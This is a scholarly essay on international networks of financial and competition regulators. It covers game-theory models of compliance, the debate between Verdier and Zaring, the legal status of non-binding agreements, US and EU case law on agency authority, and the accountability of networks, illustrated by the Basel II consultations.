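Now suppose the two regulators have agreed on strict capital rules for banks. Each can apply them strictly or laxly. The first number in each cell is the first regulator's payoff.

| | Second regulator strict | Second regulator lax |
|---|---|---|
| **First regulator strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First regulator lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second regulator is strict, the first gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If the second is lax, the first gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. The same is true in reverse, so each regulator does better by being lax whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Verdier thinks that international efforts to raise prudential standards (rules meant to keep financial firms from failing) have this structure. The regulator in Singer's dilemma can escape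 it only if foreign regulators tighten their rules and keep them tight.

Regulators in a network meet repeatedly, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The more they care about the future, the stronger that reason is. Let the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one point received in the next round. A regulator with a d of 0.9 is patient, and one with a d of 0.3 cares mostly about the present.

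Suppose that each regulator stays strict until it discovers that the other has been lax, and is then lax for good. Staying strict forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A regulator that cheats gets 4 in every round until the other notices, and 2 in every round after that. If the breach goes unnoticed for k rounds, cheating is worth (4 − 2dᵏ)/(1 − d). Strictness is at least as good as cheating when

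3 ≥ 4 − 2dᵏ, which means dᵏ ≥ 1/2.

| Rounds before the other regulator notices (k) | Lowest d at which strictness lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Even a fairly impatient regulator will keep the agreement if breaches come to light after one round, but only a patient one will if they take four. If nobody would ever notice a breach, no amount of patience is enough. For a regulator that sees a one-in-five chance each round that a new government will scrap the arrangement, d can be no higher than 0.8. That regulator will stay strict if the others would catch a breach within three rounds, but not if they would need four.

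The calculation separates monitoring from punishment, which Verdier puts together. The network in the example has no power to punish anyone, but each regulator retaliates by loosening its own rules, and that is enough when detection is quick. A network does need a way to find out what its members are doing. If it cannot inspect them, it has to rely on their patience, and agencies with changing leaders and impatient legislatures may have little.

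The example's assumptions also favor networks in some respects. Permanent retaliation is the harshest threat available, and regulators may not carry it out if both would do better by resuming cooperation. In a committee with dozens of members, going lax to punish one of them also hurts those who kept their word. The temptation to cheat can also grow, perhaps because memories of the last crisis have faded. If the reward for being lax while the other is strict rises from 4 to 5, the required d rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when k is 1, and from 0.84 to 0.90 when k is 4.

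For bank rules, k is probably large. Verdier points out that a regulator can keep its rules in line with the international standard while quietly telling its examiners to be less zealous, cutting their numbers, or not using its powers. In the 1990s and 2000s, US agencies let banks expand into subprime mortgages and derivatives through a long series of obscure technical rulings. Even domestic regulators found the combined effect hard to grasp, and foreign regulators had little chance of doing so. Andrew Walter, whose study of East Asia after the 1997 crisis Verdier relies on, used the term "mock compliance" for what happened when governments formally adopted international standards but ignored them in practice because powerful domestic interests objected.

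Many scholars expect markets to monitor compliance. Simmons's model, for example, relies on market pressure to spread capital rules. But Verdier objects that lenders and depositors who expect the government to rescue a bank have little reason to care how little capital it has, while its shareholders profit from the extra risk. He argues that if markets kept banks' borrowing within safe limits, capital rules would be unnecessary. His objection is compatible with Simmons's evidence that countries adopted the rules, but it implies that adoption is a poor measure of how strictly they apply them.

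Cooperation is even harder when an international bank fails. Most commentators think that a single proceeding for all of the bank's creditors would be more efficient than a separate one in each country. But when a bank fails, some countries hold more of its assets than they need to pay local creditors, who press them to keep everything. Regulators foresee this and don't believe each other's promises to share. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, said that global banks are "global in life but national in death." Repeated dealing helps little because a large international bank may fail only once in a regulator's career.

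Ahdieh cites the Belgian-French bank Dexia as evidence that cooperation is possible even here. When Dexia got into trouble in 2008, authorities in Belgium, France and Luxembourg coordinated successfully. But these countries are neighbours in the European Union with many other dealings to protect, so it is hard to know whether regulators with weaker ties would have succeeded too.

His better argument is that some apparent enforcement problems are really problems of trust. In the stag hunt, another standard game, two hunters get 4 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who is cooperating, but each fears being left to hunt the stag alone. With these payoffs, a hunter should go after the stag if he thinks the other is at least 40% likely to do so. Ahdieh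 suggests that insider trading may work this way, with each regulator willing to enforce the law against its own firms if others are doing the same. A network that shows its members what the others are doing could make them confident enough to cooperate.

What a network needs therefore depends largely on whether a regulator gains more by being lax while the others are strict or by being strict along with them. In the first case the network needs a way to detect laxity, while in the second reassurance may be enough. For bank capital, Verdier has good reasons to think that regulators gain more by being lax, at least in calm times. For insider trading, the answer probably varies from country to country.

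### Zaring's defence

Zaring replied to Verdier on Opinio Juris, in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*. His main objection is that Verdier's three case studies show that networks often fail, but cannot show whether they fail more often than other international institutions. States break treaties and ignore customary law too, so demanding perfect compliance from networks alone is unrealistic. Zaring gives more weight to the Basel Committee's early achievements than to its later disagreements, though he largely accepts that IOSCO's cooperation stopped at coordinating enforcement.

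This is a strong objection, because a binding treaty does not automatically make breaches visible. Haas, writing about treaty compliance, finds that self-reporting has little effect without independent verification. In the example, a treaty without inspectors leaves k unchanged, though it may make the consequences of getting caught worse. One of Zaring's comparisons is weaker. He suggests that networks of human rights lawyers may have done more than the International Criminal Court to create global standards of criminal law, but such networks can include many people who hold no public office, so their success is weak evidence about regulators.

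Zaring is also skeptical of grand bargains. In his view, the United Nations, the International Court of Justice and the Law of the Sea Convention became rigid and often inactive because they signed up many countries. He makes an exception for the World Trade Organization, which is awkward for his argument. WTO members can trade concessions across sectors, and a dispute settlement procedure backs up the rules. Verdier says networks lack both features. One exception doesn't prove that these features explain the WTO's success, but it is the comparison Zaring's side most needs to address.

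He also argues that there is nothing wrong with coordination. People sign contracts because both sides expect to benefit, and nobody calls a contract a failure for that reason. Specialists may also notice opportunities to coordinate that diplomats at a summit would miss. Both points seem right, and they matter because much of what regulators need from each other is routine help with investigations and paperwork.

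He is less convincing when he compares regulators to specialist firms, which have no trouble making contracts even though they produce only one good. Such a firm can use money to compensate the other party for almost any concession, but a securities commission cannot pay a foreign counterpart to accept its disclosure form.

Zaring adds that few defenders of networks claimed as much as Verdier suggests. Slaughter said that networks would not replace states, and Raustiala expected them to complement treaties. Zaring had proposed that networks make rules while other institutions judge disputes. He associates only one theorist, David Mitrany, who wrote in the aftermath of the League of Nations, with the view that networks should come before everything else.

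Zaring then conceded that the Basel Committee and the other economic networks, supposedly the best of their kind, had mounted almost no international response as the 2008 financial crisis unfolded. IOSCO had offered bland speeches and promises of further study, and the Financial Stability Forum, the forerunner of the Financial Stability Board, had produced no serious response. The G20's political leaders had taken over. Zaring wrote that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work," and he ended by endorsing them only with reservations.

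The concession weakens the case for networks because speed was supposed to be their great advantage over treaties. Ahdieh also accepts that networks may be too slow for some circumstances. In a banking panic, they have only days to act. Academic interest in them fell as well. Ahdieh counted references to such networks in law journals and found a peak in 2010, followed by a steady decline.

Drezner assesses the same crisis more positively in a working paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. He concludes that global economic governance worked on the whole, based on economic outcomes, policies and the resilience of institutions. His verdict covers the entire system, including national leaders and formal institutions, so it is compatible with Zaring's concession if other parts of that system did what the networks did not.

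### Who is right, and what would settle the rest

Verdier has the stronger argument on enforcement. Neither Zaring nor Ahdieh shows that a network can make its members follow a burdensome rule when they gain by breaking it and the others cannot detect the breach, and Ahdieh admits that networks' ability to enforce rules may often be inadequate. Ahdieh is more persuasive on distributive conflict, as long as every regulator would rather accept the other's standard than have no common standard. Zaring is right that Verdier's cases cannot show treaties to be better. By 2013 Verdier had conceded part of this, writing that some problems of international finance may be intractable and that no institution could resolve a true deadlock.

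That later article raises a further difficulty for the 2009 argument. Verdier now attributed a standard's success or failure to what regulators, large financial firms and the most powerful governments want. A standard usually succeeds if at least one of these groups strongly supports it and the others accept it. If these preferences explain why stricter rules fail, then the use of networks would not be the underlying cause, and a treaty might fail for the same reason, since the same groups would lobby over it.

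In a later article on transnational enforcement, Verdier argues that an alternative to both forms, a single powerful state enforcing rules across borders, may often be the best attainable outcome. Its leadership can sometimes make wider cooperation possible, as it did with bribery and tax evasion. The leading state still depends on help from others, which limits what it can do alone.

To compare networks with treaties fairly, researchers would need similar problems that governments had handled in both ways, and measures of compliance that did not come from the governments themselves. They would also have to account for the possibility that governments sign treaties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make treaties look more effective than they are.

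A change within a single network might be more revealing. If members began to inspect each other and then applied their rules more strictly, with no treaty or new crisis to explain it, that would show that networks can fix their inability to monitor. If inspectors reported breaches and members kept breaking the rules, Verdier's case would be stronger than the example with two regulators suggests. The G20's involvement offers a test of issue linkage, because its leaders can make trades across subjects, which separate networks cannot do. A regulator accepting a standard it had long resisted, after its government had gained something in another field, would be evidence of linkage.

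## What legal authority networks have: charters, court rulings and domestic law

The networks' founding texts support Verdier's point that a network cannot punish its members, since their drafters took care to claim no legal power. In 1975 the Basel Committee issued its first agreement, which divided the supervision of international banks between home and host countries. According to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*, the committee called it a "concordat" to show that it lacked the legal force of a treaty.

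Under the Basel Committee's current charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force, but members make seven commitments. These include applying the committee's standards at home by the deadline it sets, undergoing reviews of whether their rules match those standards, and promoting global financial stability "and not solely national interests" in the committee's work. A bank supervisor could hardly cite the commitment to global stability in a domestic court to justify exceeding its powers, because those powers come from a statute that only the legislature can amend.

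Securities regulators have even more freedom, since under IOSCO's by-laws its standards are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. A commission that helps draft a standard expresses no view about what its own rules should be, so it may decline to adopt that standard. The by-laws provide for formal sanctions, from suspension of voting rights to expulsion, only for members that repeatedly fail to pay their contributions.

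IOSCO has legal personality, which networks in the strict sense lack. Marcacci (2012), in *IOSCO*, explains that this personality comes from domestic law. A 1987 Quebec statute incorporated IOSCO and enabled it to make contracts, own property and sue. In 1999, the year its secretariat moved to Madrid, a Spanish law recognized IOSCO as a public utility association. Both jurisdictions left its governance to its own by-laws. IOSCO therefore has roughly the legal status of a large charity, which gives it no authority over stock exchanges.

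The competition authorities claimed even less legal authority. In the memorandum that set up the International Competition Network in 2001, they ruled out any rule-making function and left each agency to decide "whether and how to implement" the network's recommendations. They planned no permanent secretariat, but the network's *Operational Framework* (2025) provides for a secretariat staffed by member agencies. It also treats a steering group decision as consensual when almost all of the group's members support it or abstain, so the others can overrule a dissenting agency on the network's plans. That power does not extend to the agency's domestic law, because participation still creates no binding obligations for members or for the companies they investigate.

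### Borrowed authority

A network's authority comes from its members, whose national rules are the only ones that bind firms. The Basel Committee expects each country to incorporate the committee's standards through its own rule-making process. In the United States, the banking agencies usually publish a proposed rule, consider comments and issue a final rule, which a bank can challenge in court.

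IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) shows how a non-binding text can shape national law. It sets a common standard for how securities regulators help with each other's investigations. Signatories state that they do not intend to create legal obligations or override domestic law, but a regulator can sign only after showing that its domestic law allows it to do what the memorandum describes.

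An applicant answers a questionnaire about its legal powers and attaches the relevant statutes. A team that includes enforcement specialists from other members checks whether those statutes support the answers. One required power is the ability to obtain bank and brokerage records that show who owns an account and where the money went. The chairs of three IOSCO bodies then accept or reject the application. A regulator that lacks a required power can commit to seeking it, and IOSCO puts that regulator on a separate list until it obtains the power. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight* describes how the South Korean and Uruguayan regulators moved from that list to full membership of the arrangement, after reviewers had found that changes were necessary.

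The SEC gained the main power it needed in 1988, when Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act to let it investigate on behalf of a foreign securities authority, even if the conduct would not violate American law. The SEC has to consider whether the foreign authority would do the same for it and whether helping would harm the US public interest. Other regulators needed a politician's consent. The chair of the Ontario Securities Commission signed the IOSCO memorandum in 2002, but the signature could take effect only if the province's finance minister approved, according to Investment Executive's *IOSCO memorandum signed by OSC* (2002).

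Suppose the French regulator suspects someone of insider trading through an account in Montevideo. It writes to the Uruguayan regulator, setting out the facts, the purpose of the request and the French laws at issue. The Uruguayan regulator then uses its own powers and procedures to order the bank to produce the records. A French official may sit in on an interview if Uruguayan law allows it, but cannot order anyone in Uruguay to answer questions. It doesn't matter whether the trade would have been illegal in Uruguay.

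The Uruguayan regulator may refuse if helping would violate domestic law or if prosecutors there have already charged the same person over the same facts. It may also refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest". It must give reasons for refusing, but the French regulator cannot appeal. The bank, however, breaks Uruguayan law if it refuses to hand over the records.

Networks therefore bypass legislatures only in part, although they are usually described as a way around them. Legislators did not negotiate IOSCO's memorandum, but a regulator that lacked the powers it required could not sign until the law had changed. Legislators still lost influence over the content of the law, because by the time a regulator asks them for a new power, its foreign counterparts have already settled what that power should be.

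### When a text is non-binding

Regulators put so many disclaimers in their documents partly because a document's title has little bearing on whether it is a treaty under international law. A text that two states call a memorandum, a declaration or the minutes of a meeting can be a treaty if it records commitments under international law. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the two countries' foreign ministers were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had intended only to record a political understanding, but the court examined the text and found that he had accepted obligations.

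An agency head is less likely than a foreign minister to commit a state by accident, because foreign ministers can conclude treaties by virtue of office, while the head of a securities commission ordinarily needs specific authority. But lawyers disagree about the status of agreements between agencies. Some think they bind only the agencies, some think they bind the agencies' states, and some think they have no legal effect unless the parties clearly intended one.

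The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law, is working on these questions. In 2023 it added non-legally binding international agreements to its programme and appointed the French lawyer Mathias Forteau to lead the work. He presented a first report in 2024, on the scope of the topic and how to approach it, and proposed draft conclusions in a second report in 2025. The main issues are how to tell a binding agreement from a non-binding one and what legal effects a non-binding agreement may still have. For instance, a state might rely in good faith on what another state promised in one.

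The commission is preparing guidance rather than a treaty. Some governments worry that even guidance could make non-binding agreements more formal and so less useful. Regulators' networks would probably benefit most from a clear answer on the status of agreements between agencies, which has mattered little so far because the agencies seldom take each other to court.

### What the European Commission may sign

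The governments of EU member states have been more willing to litigate. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled three times on whether the European Commission, the EU's executive, could agree a text with a foreign government without the Council, where those governments sit.

The first case concerned the Commission's 1991 competition agreement with the United States, the source of the practice of positive comity. France asked the court to annul the Commission's act of signing it. In *France v Commission* (C-327/91), decided in 1994, the Commission argued that this was an administrative agreement, which it could make because it already enforced competition law within the Community. The court held that the agreement was binding, so the Community could be liable for breaking it, and that under the treaty only the Council could conclude such agreements. It found that the Commission's powers over companies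 inside the Community did not change this. The Council and the Commission approved the agreement properly in 1995, and the competition authorities on both sides went on using it.

The Commission won the second case, *France v Commission* (C-233/02), in 2004. It had negotiated guidelines with US officials on how regulators on the two sides should consult each other about new technical rules for goods. France argued that the guidelines, too, needed the Council's approval. The court treated the parties' intention as decisive. Both sides had said that they would apply the guidelines voluntarily and had not meant to bind themselves, so the treaty's procedure for international agreements did not apply.

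But the court did not accept that the Commission may adopt any non-binding text it likes. It said the division of powers between the institutions still mattered, a qualification that became important twelve years later.

The third case concerned money that Switzerland, which is not an EU member, contributes to development in the newer member states under a non-binding memorandum. After Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the Commission negotiated an addendum to cover Croatia and signed it without asking the Council to approve the final text. The Commission argued that the Council had authorized the negotiations and that the result matched what the Council wanted. In *Council v Commission* (C-660/13), decided in 2016, the court annulled the decision to sign. It held that deciding whether a negotiated text serves the Union's interests is policy-making, which the EU treaties assign to the Council,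 and that the Commission's role of representing the Union abroad does not include that decision. To avoid disruption, the court left the effects of the signature in place until a new decision could replace the annulled one.

After the third case, the Commission cannot be sure of its authority merely because a document is not binding under international law. This matters for networks because the Commission belongs to several, including the International Competition Network. The ruling may not cover every technical guideline that Commission officials help to write. The Swiss addendum was a political bargain over a country's financial contribution, which seems very different from a checklist for merger investigations, but the limits of the ruling remain uncertain.

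EU legislators can avoid uncertainty about an agency's powers by specifying what it may do. The regulation that created the European Securities and Markets Authority in 2010 allows it to make administrative arrangements with foreign supervisors, but these create no legal obligations for the EU or its member states. The authority can therefore exchange information without asking the Council each time, but it cannot promise that the EU will adopt a particular rule.

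### Reporting to Congress

US law relies more on disclosure than on prior approval. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the executive branch must send Congress the international agreements it concludes without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. The act originally covered only binding agreements, so an agency could avoid it by writing a nonbinding memorandum.

Congress narrowed that gap in December 2022 with an amendment to the annual defence bill. Since September 2023, the act has also applied to "qualifying non-binding instruments" with foreign governments, international organizations or other foreign entities. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the leaders of the foreign affairs committees ask for it in writing. The amendment exempts instruments made under defence and intelligence authorities. An agency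 must send the State Department the text of a qualifying instrument within 15 days of concluding it, and the department reports to Congress monthly.

Most regulators' memoranda probably fall below the foreign policy threshold. An arrangement for sharing trading records is unlikely to concern the Secretary of State, but a joint commitment by regulators from the largest economies might. Even then, the act gives Congress notice of the text but no power to veto it. Earlier notice still makes it harder for an agency to present legislators with a settled international text they have never heard of.

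### Presidential control of independent agencies

Presidential control has tightened much more than congressional oversight. Many US regulators in these networks are independent agencies, which Congress designed to be partly independent of the White House. Their leaders typically serve fixed terms, and by statute the president could dismiss most of them only for a cause such as neglect of duty.

In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), that put these agencies under White House supervision. They must submit significant proposed and final rules for review before publication and consult regularly on their policies and priorities. The White House budget office can adjust their spending to fit the president's priorities, within the law. Officials may not present a legal interpretation as the position of the United States if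 it contradicts the president or the attorney general, unless one of the two has authorized it.

The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation and supervision of banks, which is the work it does in the Basel Committee. The order doesn't expressly require the White House to approve what the Federal Reserve accepts in Basel, because an international standard is not itself a US rule. But the White House can review the rule that would put the standard into effect, so a negotiator who ignores its views risks agreeing to a standard that never becomes US law.

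The Supreme Court then removed much of the agencies' legal protection. In March 2025 the president had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter (not Anne-Marie Slaughter, the theorist of networks). He cited no cause that met the statute's requirements and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Rebecca Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss her.

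The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must answer to the president, and the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues in federal court, and the majority considered all of these executive functions. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss the commissioners. The ruling formally covers one agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) finds that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

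On the same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, five justices upheld the rule that the president can dismiss its governors only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the historical example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which had also operated outside presidential control. In dissent, Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

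The tension is greatest in bank regulation, the area that matters most to the Basel Committee. The historical argument for protecting the Federal Reserve's governors from removal without cause concerns monetary policy, but the Federal Reserve also writes and enforces binding rules for banks, much as the Federal Trade Commission does for other companies. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) says it is still unclear how far the Federal Reserve may exercise such executive power while its governors keep this protection.

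### Theories that rely on autonomy

How much this change matters to the theory of networks depends on how a network is defined. Anne-Marie Slaughter's definition doesn't require members to be independent of their governments, so the Federal Trade Commission's dealings abroad still count. Keohane and Nye's excludes dealings that a chief executive closely guides, but a president who can dismiss commissioners does not necessarily guide their work. A president is unlikely to monitor every request for trading records, and those requests will probably continue as before. The White House is more likely to intervene over a disputed standard that would cost large American companies money.

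The agency-interest explanation is in more difficulty. On this explanation, officials join networks partly to gain some freedom from their own governments, and Bach and Newman's finding that independent regulators were more likely to join is among the best evidence for it. If it is right, US agencies should become less active in networks as presidential control tightens, or active mainly where the president wants them to be. If they remain about as active as before, autonomy was probably less important than the explanation suggests. The Federal Reserve is an imperfect comparison, because its governors have kept their protection from removal but the White House can review its bank rules.

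Singer's account needs less revision, because the regulators in it already answered to the legislature. The Supreme Court similarly wrote that insulating agencies from the president does not produce "a promised land of technocratic governance" and often makes them more subservient to Congress. On that view, the ruling changes which politicians US regulators have to satisfy. Congress still controls the regulators' statutes and budgets, but the president can now threaten to fire them.

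Tighter presidential control could ease the lack of issue linkage that Verdier identified, because a president who directs both a securities commission and the trade negotiators could combine their concessions in one deal. But it would also reduce continuity. Foreign regulators may expect a new president to abandon what the last one's appointees agreed, and so have less reason to make the changes an agreement requires. The more often presidents used regulators this way, the more regulators' meetings would resemble ordinary diplomacy.

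### Influence without legal power

Despite these legal limits, networks can influence regulators that have no obligation to follow them. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes, for example, that many regulators outside the Committee have implemented its standards.

Expertise explains part of this. Adopting a text that specialists from the largest markets have already debated takes a small regulator fewer resources than writing its own. Zaring (2005), in *Informal Procedure, Hard and Soft, in International Administration*, describes how IOSCO's members compared their practices and recommended the most attractive ones to regulators around the world. He also quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Macey, who called the result nakedly imperialistic because poorer countries received practices that rich ones had devised.

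Market access, which the power explanation relies on, is a stronger incentive where firms want to do business abroad. It works without any international obligation because a state may decide under its own law which firms to admit.

Networks can also apply peer pressure. *A Paradigm of Global Financial Regulation* (Zaring, 2014) describes how the Financial Stability Board reviews whether its members have carried out the reforms they agreed to, alongside assessments by the International Monetary Fund. The board's charter creates no legal obligations either, but few finance ministries want their peers to discuss a bad report about them.

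IOSCO has gone furthest in penalizing regulators that don't sign its non-binding memorandum. In 2013 it decided to phase in restrictions on members that had not signed. They were to lose their votes, their places on policy committees and the right to nominate candidates for leadership positions (Flanagan 2013). IOSCO's by-laws now require national regulators to sign in order to be ordinary members, except those that already were in September 2013. A newcomer that doesn't sign can still join as an associate, which can speak but not vote at the annual meeting of members' presidents.

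## To whom networks answer, and whom they leave out

IOSCO can deny a regulator a vote for not signing a non-binding memorandum. When officials have that kind of influence, it matters who can hold them to account. *The Accountability of Government Networks* (Slaughter 2001) uses "accountability" in its everyday sense, meaning that people who exercise power on behalf of others must answer for misusing it. The article collects objections from several international lawyers. These objections describe different faults that need different remedies, though critics often call them all a "lack of accountability".

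### Four objections

In 1997, Philip Alston objected that networks moved decisions out of relatively open settings "into the back rooms" and so bypassed national politics.

Picciotto (1997) argues in *Networks in International Economic Integration* that informality and secrecy leave regulators' direct contacts with a "chronic lack of legitimacy". For example, two countries' tax authorities may agree in advance how a multinational should price the goods its subsidiaries sell each other, which affects how much profit each country can tax. When Picciotto wrote, the authorities did not publish these agreements. Even the company might have little part in the talks and receive no detailed reasons for the result.

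Officials defended the secrecy because they needed flexibility to reconcile national and international demands. The features that Picciotto criticized therefore attracted the participants, and a reform that removed those features might also remove the reason to cooperate. A treaty does not necessarily end the secrecy, since tax treaties authorize many of these negotiations.

Picciotto adds that technical language can hide political choices. According to Raymond Mikesell's memoir of the talks that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), officials based countries' proposed quotas on what would be politically acceptable, then presented the figures as scientific to make them easier to accept.

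Slaughter also quotes Stephen Toope, who called networks "sites of power, and potentially of exclusion and inequality". He feared that, because they operate out of sight, they might be even less accountable than some states. Publishing a network's minutes would do little for countries that are not members.

Joseph Weiler doubted the usual remedy of giving the public access to documents. He was writing about the European Union, where national officials sit on a web of committees that help make and apply detailed rules. If people don't know what officials are doing, he asked, "which documents will you ask to see?" Slaughter reports that Weiler could not even get an agreed figure from the EU's institutions for the number of committees.

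Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer defended these committees. They studied the ones on food regulation and found officials working towards shared solutions instead of bargaining for national positions. Weiler accepted that officials deliberated in this way but still thought the committees undemocratic. He argued that their members came from an elite and did not notice their own biases, and that equal access for everyone would destroy the conditions that made deliberation possible. This last problem is close to Picciotto's dilemma and is the hardest part of the criticism to answer.

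### Who approved the network

Slaughter replies that accountability depends on a network's setting. When officials meet inside a treaty organization, national legislatures have usually approved it and can, at least in theory, cut its funding or withdraw. When officials meet under an executive agreement, only the heads of government have approved the arrangement, and those leaders may be part of the problem. She cites John Peterson's finding that American and European leaders used their 1990s agreements to reward some domestic interest groups over others. Consumers, environmentalists and labour had reason to worry, and Slaughter expected them to press their legislatures to respond.

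Spontaneous networks, which need no outside approval, are the hardest case for accountability. Their members might use foreign allies to win a dispute at home, and this might produce a policy that the typical voter doesn't want. Slaughter notes that nobody had established how often this happens.

Most of these networks can only make recommendations, but Slaughter rejects the defence that this makes them mere talking shops. She argues that officials who are looking for guidance, and are besieged by consultants offering advice, find it safe to adopt a model rule that a global body of regulators has endorsed. She cites a World Bank official who thought that spreading information had done more to align national policies than deliberate or coercive efforts had. If that is right, even a network that only exchanges information has power, though it is far from clear how voters could hold an official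 to account for circulating a good template.

Slaughter is more sympathetic to a defence based on central bank independence. Many countries insulate their central bankers from politics, so she asks why they should face tighter political control when they coordinate with foreign colleagues. This defence works better for interest rates than for capital rules, the Basel Committee's main business. Barr and Miller (2006) emphasize in *Global Administrative Law* that capital rules involve trade-offs between policies and social values. A central banker has no special authority to decide how much small-business lending a country should give up for safer banks.

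### Information agencies and networks of legislators

Slaughter's remedies include public information agencies, modelled on EU bodies such as the European Environment Agency. That agency collects and publishes data and helps national officials work together, but it cannot give them orders. Slaughter suggests governments could create a similar global agency for securities. It would gather information from national regulators, publish it and bring outside groups into the discussion.

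This would partly meet Weiler's objection, because the agency would publish material without waiting for someone to ask for the right document. It would also reveal some of what happens in Alston's back rooms. Heads of state would have to set up the agency, and by doing so they would knowingly approve the networks it served. But regulators formed networks largely to avoid negotiations at that level, and they could still keep their most sensitive discussions away from the agency.

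A more ambitious version would let citizens bring complaints. Slaughter's model is the environmental commission that Canada, Mexico and the United States created alongside their 1990s free trade agreement. A private group could complain to its secretariat that one of the three governments was failing to enforce its own environmental laws. If the secretariat found the complaint credible enough, the three environment ministers voted on whether it should investigate. If they approved, the secretariat collected evidence from both sides and from experts, and the ministers voted again on whether to publish the record. Campaigners could use a published record to shame the government, but nobody ruled on whether it had broken the law. The obvious weakness is that the accused government's own minister voted at both stages.

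Networks of legislators would address Alston's complaint about national politics more directly. Members of the committees that oversee securities regulation in several countries could meet, compare what their regulators had told them and coordinate new laws. Slaughter (2004) suggests in *Disaggregated Sovereignty* that they might also issue their own code of best practice to compete with the regulators' version. Keohane and Nye found that international institutions lack politicians who answer directly to voters, and these networks would supply some.

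There were a few precedents for networks of legislators. Parliamentarians founded an environmental group, GLOBE, in 1989, and others held the first conference of a Parliamentary Network on the World Bank in 2000. This network had no official connection to the bank, so its members could not require the bank to answer their questions. Legislators also have weaker reasons than regulators to attend such meetings. A securities commission needs foreign records to win its cases, while Slaughter observes that some members of the US Congress fear voters will see a trip abroad as a junket.

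Slaughter also wants officials to answer to their own public for their work abroad as fully as for their work at home. The American consumer group Public Citizen turned this idea into a specific demand that US agencies follow domestic procedure whenever they negotiated common standards. According to Slaughter, the agencies would keep a public record and invite comments on the positions they planned to take.

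### Notice, reasons and review

Lawyers at New York University developed a broader version of this approach. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart argued in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005) that a little-noticed and not yet unified body of administrative law was already influencing global governance. As Barr and Miller explain, the term "global administrative law" covers the procedures and standards that apply to international regulatory decisions, including those of informal networks. It is partly a description of existing practice and partly a proposal for improving it.

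A network could adopt procedures like those that bind agencies at home (notice, comment, reasons and review), or national law could impose them on the officials who take part. Stewart (2006), in *U.S. Administrative Law*, calls the first approach "top down" and the second "bottom up", and thinks American law could be a useful starting point for both. Public Citizen's demand is an example of the bottom-up approach.

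Requiring networks to give notice and reasons responds to the criticisms of Alston and Picciotto without abolishing the networks. But regulators will accept only so much procedure. Barr and Miller warn that if the requirements are too heavy, negotiators may move to even more informal settings, and the public would learn less than before.

### Who commented on the second Basel accord

The Basel Committee put part of this programme into practice. It had negotiated its 1988 capital accord in closed meetings and then announced the result. For the second accord, released in June 2004, it published three rounds of proposals, invited comments on each, and posted comments on its website. US bank regulators held their own consultation in 2003 on how to apply the accord and what position to take in the remaining negotiations, much as Public Citizen wanted.

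| Consultation | Comments | Who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 1999 | More than 200 | Banks, industry associations and other interested parties |
| Basel Committee, 2001 | 259 | Mostly large industry players; one community group |
| Basel Committee, 2003 | 187 | Mostly banks and industry groups |
| US agencies, 2003 | 125 | Mostly industry; more than 25 community organizations |

Community groups sent fewer than one in 250 of the comments in the 2001 round, but at least one in five in the American consultation. Most of these groups wrote about how the accord would affect investments in community development and small businesses, a subject they already followed. Barr and Miller suggest that people are more likely to understand what is at stake, and how to take part, when the process takes place in their own country. The 2001 proposal and its supporting documents ran to 541 pages,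 from which a local charity would have had to work out that its funding was at risk.

A milder form of Weiler's objection still holds. People knew which documents to read, but few outside the industry had the time and expertise to read them. Domestic consultation did not always help either. When the US agencies sought comments on technical guidance for measuring risk, they received only 18, almost all from large banks. Industry also dominated regulators' meetings on the Volcker Rule, a purely American measure, so networks are not the only cause of the imbalance.

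It is harder to tell whether the comments changed anything. The committee lowered the capital charge for lending to small businesses and relaxed its plans for operational risk (the risk of losses from failures such as fraud or computer breakdowns). Banks had complained about both. But the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had also opposed the draft because of its effect on small firms, and he had more influence than anyone who sent in comments. Barr and Miller admit they cannot separate the effect of the comments from that of the regulators' own discussions.

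The committee did fairly well at giving reasons. It repeatedly studied how the accord would affect banks' capital, using data from more than 350 banks in over 40 countries, and published the results. Outsiders also learned a lot from public quarrels between US agencies. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, criticized the accord's complexity in speeches and before Congress, while the Federal Reserve largely supported it. Countries with a single bank regulator would not have had this accidental source of transparency.

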